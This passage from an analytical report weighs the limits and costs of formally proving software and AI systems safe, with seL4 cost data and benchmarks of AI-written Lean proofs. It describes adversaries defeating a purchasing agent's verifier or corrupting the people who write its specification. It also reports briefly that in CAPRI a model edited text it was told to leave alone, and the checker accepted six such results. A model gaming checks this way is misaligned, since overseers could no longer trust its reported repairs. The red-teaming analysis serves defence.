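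The critics' main answer is that an adversary will attack whatever the proof assumes. In the exchange over Dickson's critique, Omohundro suggested that engineers could write their rules for safe bridges in Lean, so that an AI would have to prove its design followed them. A critic replied that he could follow today's rules and still design a bridge to collapse, because the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wanted proofs that covered every attack open to a specified class of adversary.

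Someone has to specify that class of attacks, and a serious attack may fall outside it, as covert channels fell outside Bell and LaPadula's model. Another critic asked how anyone could specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. He thought it was feasible to prove that a program resists attack, but proving that it poses no threat to other systems would require a description of everything it might affect.

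Adversaries can also exploit safeguards. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a device that destroys its own parts when it detects tampering gives attackers an easy way to disable it. Similarly, a rival who cannot make the purchasing agent place a bad order could send it strange offers until its verifier blocks everything. An adversary can also persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who choose the specification.

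The reasoning about one bad input in a billion also applies to a proof's assumptions. If an assumption fails in one situation in a billion, the failure hardly matters when situations arise by chance, but the assumption offers no protection against an adversary who can bring that situation about. Adversarial pressure therefore favours proof when the adversary cannot affect the assumptions. A password check can come close to meeting this condition if outsiders cannot tamper with the processor and the specification existed before the program. Adversarial pressure undermines a proof that assumes suppliers are honest, or that depends on a compiler the adversary wrote or on a world model the agent searches for its most attractive plans.

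Partial proofs are also less valuable against an attacker. If a program has 20 equally likely faults and a proof removes 19, accidental failures fall by 95 per cent. But an attacker needs only one fault, so the proof may help the defenders very little if the last one is easy to find.

A regulator with a safety proof should therefore ask, for each assumption, who could make it false and what they would gain. For the purchasing agent, the health service would pay people to pose as suppliers and try to sell the agent fake insulin. It would learn more from these attempts than from another million ordinary orders.

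## The cost of proof

The health service can hire people to pose as dishonest suppliers fairly cheaply, but proofs have usually cost far more. De Moura writes that cost has always been the obstacle to using them widely. Sceptics have long objected that a proof costs more than the faults it removes, and that programmers must prove their work again whenever they change the program. AI systems can now write proofs, so it matters how much of the cost came from writing them.

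### What seL4 cost

The best-documented case is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Kleppmann reports that, as of 2009, verifying its 8,700 lines of C code had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and about half a day's work for every line of code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) breaks the effort down further.

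| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the detailed design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code matches the design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The total comes to $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using the same tools could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, or $127 a line. They put the cost of a high-grade security certificate, which gives less assurance, at about $1,000 a line. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) compares seL4 with Pistachio, an unverified kernel that a skilled university team had built a few years earlier for a third to a half of the cost.

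The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an early port to another processor. An earlier stage of proving had led to about 250 corrections to the design and specification. Dividing 20.5 person-years by the roughly 394 faults found through proving gives nearly three weeks of work for each. Many of the faults were typing mistakes, which hardly warrant that much work, but finding a security hole in a military drone would.

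The cost of later changes varied widely.

| Change to seL4 | Time to make it | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing steps | 1 day | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and related features | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not reported (under 5% of the code) | About 1 person-year |

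The last change was small but took a lot of proof work because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. So the old objection is partly right. Programmers cannot judge how much proof work a change will need from the number of lines they alter, although they do not have to prove everything again each time. They also save some work because, as Klein and colleagues note, a verified kernel needs no fixes for implementation bugs.

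A developer on the seL4 mailing list called updating the proofs "significant work" but said the team could keep up. The team tried to choose changes that suited the existing design, and some experimental features went unverified for a long time. Besides requiring this work, proof therefore delayed features that users might have wanted.

### Kleppmann's argument

Kleppmann wrote in December 2025 that, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving that there are none. He argued that AI would soon change this. Proofs are expensive because they take a great deal of skilled labour, and he guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write them. If AI can do the work, developers can afford to verify much more software. Any steps the AI invents do little harm, because the proof checker rejects them.

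He also expected demand to rise, because he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He thought full automation was likely within a few years, and that the main obstacle would then be persuading engineers that formal methods had become practical.

However, AI also makes unverified software cheaper. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents a line. When he wrote, AI could not yet prove the compiler correct. If AI cuts the cost of code and the cost of proof by the same factor, a developer who compares the two will still find proof expensive. But Kleppmann compares the cost of proof with the cost of bugs, and a bug can do just as much damage when the code was cheap to write.

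### How well AI proves programs correct

AI has improved quickly on small programs. When the Vericoding collection came out, the reported success rate in Lean was 27 per cent. Yao tested GPT-5.4 in several ways on 423 specifications from that collection, made up of all 189 tasks in Verina and 234 from two other parts.

| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 423 |
|---|---|
| Five attempts, no reasoning before answering | 24.6% |
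| Ten calls, with reasoning, a search tool and memory of earlier attempts | 60.3% |
| Fifty calls, same set-up | 95.0% |

On the Verina tasks alone, the last set-up solved 96.3 per cent. But in the experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each proved fewer than one in five of the same tasks. The models may account for part of the difference. That experiment also limited the length of each reply and had the model prove a program it had already written, whereas Yao's agent could search for useful lemmas and revise the program and proof together. A low score may therefore reflect the set-up more than what AI can do.

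Money did not limit Yao's tests. Ten calls for each of the 423 tasks cost about $65 in total at list prices, or about 25 cents per task solved, assuming that the provider charged nothing for rereading earlier text.

Whole projects are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. An agent had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best of four model configurations completed 27 projects, and ten projects were not completed by any of them. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of lemmas that many proofs could use. On the harder projects, they also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere.

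These failures matter because people spent most of their time on the same kind of work in seL4. In the stage that took eight person-years, 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that every kernel operation must preserve. The projects that AI failed to complete in Vero also depended heavily on invariants that spanned several modules.

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used 500 proof tasks from existing Lean projects, also found that models were less likely to find a proof the more definitions and lemmas it relied on, directly or indirectly. Systems tuned for mathematics did poorly on software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a test of two reasoning models on a theorem from seL4 itself. Both identified its source, but neither could prove it, even after several rounds of error messages.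 This was a single example, and newer models may do better.

Cheaper models perform much worse. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, with one attempt per model at each of 100 theorems. The best proved 12, and three proved none.

Reports from practitioners are just as mixed. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), an engineer described directing Claude Code to formalise a research paper he had co-written years earlier. Claude wrote almost all of the 2,535 lines of Lean and got about halfway through the plan. He was surprised that it worked at all, but thought he would have been much faster by hand. Claude occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on those comments. Lean reported no error, so he had to find these mistakes himself.

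By March 2026 the results looked better. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that ten Claude agents had built a small programming language in a weekend, with five proved optimisations and 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines. He wrote none of the code. However, the agents could design the language as they went and avoid styles of programming they found difficult, a freedom that engineers verifying an existing system do not have.

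### The other costs

These experiments show that writing proofs about small programs now takes very little effort, and that the effort for larger programs has started to fall. None of them repeats a project like seL4 with AI and measures how much effort that saves. The evidence is more uneven for the other kinds of effort that verification requires.

Checking a proof by computer was already cheap. The Fermat proof took about 560 processor-core hours to rebuild and check, which would cost $28 at an assumed five cents per core-hour. The seL4 team reruns its proofs automatically after every change. People still have to check that the AI proved the right statement, and this work may grow as AI writes more.

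**Writing a specification** now takes less work, at least for a first draft. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that generated 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs without any expert labelling. The paper says that verification tasks are useful only if the specifications capture the intended behaviour, and judging that takes time. In the Galois project, more than 60 per cent of the code consisted of definitions, and the engineer thought that auditing all the code properly would be very arduous. For some programs, de Moura recommends the lean-zip approach, in which a simple version serves as the specification for a faster one.

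For ordinary software, building the model means describing the programming language, the compiler and the hardware mathematically. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says there are dozens of incompatible descriptions of C and related systems, so proofs from one project are hard to use in another. It calls for shared models and expects AI to speed up the work, but does not measure any saving.

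AI may soon make keeping proofs current much less work. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on repairing 12 failed Isabelle proofs, running each of five procedures three times on each proof. Of the 180 runs, 138 produced a valid repair. Isabelle accepted another six results in which the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone. A separate program caught these, and none occurred when the model could edit only the body of the proof. But 12 proofs are too few to predict how AI would handle a change that breaks assumptions across a whole kernel, as the reply permissions did in seL4.

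Verification can also make software slower, because engineers may choose a simpler design that is easier to prove correct. In the 1970s, simplifying a kernel at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that it could be verified made it about ten times slower. By 2014 the gap was much smaller. Klein and colleagues report that seL4 took 227 processor cycles to send a short message, while their best unverified version took 188. But seL4's guaranteed response to interrupts was still about ten times slower than they thought possible, because a faster design would have required proving many more invariants. If AI could prove those invariants with little effort, engineers could use the faster design, though none of these experiments tests this.

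A proof can also make software faster. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, report that the verified compiler CompCert let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 per cent.

### If writing proofs became a hundred times cheaper

Suppose writing the proof makes up a share s of a project's total cost, and AI makes it k times cheaper while everything else stays the same. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

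s/k + (1 − s)

If s = 0.7 and k = 100, this gives

0.7/100 + 0.3 = 0.307

The project now costs about 31 per cent of what it did before. Work other than proof, which used to be 30 per cent of the cost, is now about 98 per cent of it. Even if proofs were free, the total would fall only to 30 per cent of the original cost, so any saving beyond that has to come from the other work.

The actual figures for seL4 give a better result for Kleppmann. Writing the proofs took 11 of the 22.7 person-years, so a hundredfold saving would bring the total down to 11.8. But most of the remainder is the nine person-years spent on tools, and a second project could reuse those. Its costs would be

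2.2 + 0.5 + 0.11 ≈ 2.8 person-years

which is only about 28 per cent more than the cost of the kernel without a proof. A hundredfold saving is still a guess for software of this kind, although Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days makes it less far-fetched than it would have seemed in 2014.

No guaranteed safe AI project of this size has been finished, so there are no such figures for it. Suppose that, for the agent that buys medicines, writing the proof is 20 per cent of the cost and building the world model is 60 per cent. The same hundredfold saving on the proof would still leave about 80 per cent of the original cost. To reduce the total much further, the modelling would have to get cheaper too, and no proof checker can reject a bad description of the drug trade.

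A world model also goes out of date in a way that a model of C does not, because suppliers close, prices change and new kinds of fraud appear. If the model costs 60 units to build and a third of it needs replacing every year, the health service will spend another 60 units over the next three years. In that time, the proof may be rewritten many times at almost no cost.

### Who would pay

Developers will pay for proofs if they gain from them. De Moura thinks they will, because proof can replace months of testing and certification. For example, he says a company that makes software for new chips could have AI write the software and prove it correct in hours. He also notes that Amazon's cloud business has verified Cedar, its engine for authorisation policies (rules about who may do what), and that Microsoft is verifying a cryptographic library. Both companies would suffer directly if those programs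 failed.

Developers have less incentive to prove software correct when its failures harm someone else. Kleppmann points out that users bear most of the cost of bugs, which economists call an externality. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022. That figure is a poor guide to how much proof would have saved, since a proof prevents only the faults its specification covers, but it suggests that developers have been leaving large losses to other people. AI developers competing to release new models are in the same position. A company that delays a release to finish a safety proof pays the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people who may never be its customers.

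Governments have paid for much of the work so far. DARPA funded a project to build a military drone on the seL4 kernel, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, and ARIA is paying for tools in Britain. De Moura calls each verified open-source component a permanent public good, since anyone can use it and check its proof. Markets tend to provide too little of such goods, which is the usual case for government money, so his description supports public funding, though he also makes a commercial case. Governments can also make developers pay by requiring a proof before allowing a system into use.

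The owners of critical infrastructure have a more direct interest. Bernardi and colleagues argue that software should count as infrastructure, because computer chips, data centres, the internet and hospitals all depend on it. In 2021 a software fault at the French telephone company Orange cut off emergency numbers for seven hours and indirectly caused five deaths. An owner that faces losses like these can refuse to buy software that comes without a proof. But a single hospital has little bargaining power, and if it pays for a proof on its own, every other hospital can use the result for free.

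For the purchasing agent, the costs could be divided according to who can reuse the work. The developer could pay for the proof tools and spread the cost over many customers. The government could pay for a general model of how medicines are made and shipped, which every hospital needs. The health service would still have to pay to model its own suppliers and stocks, because it holds those records and its staff will be the first to notice errors.
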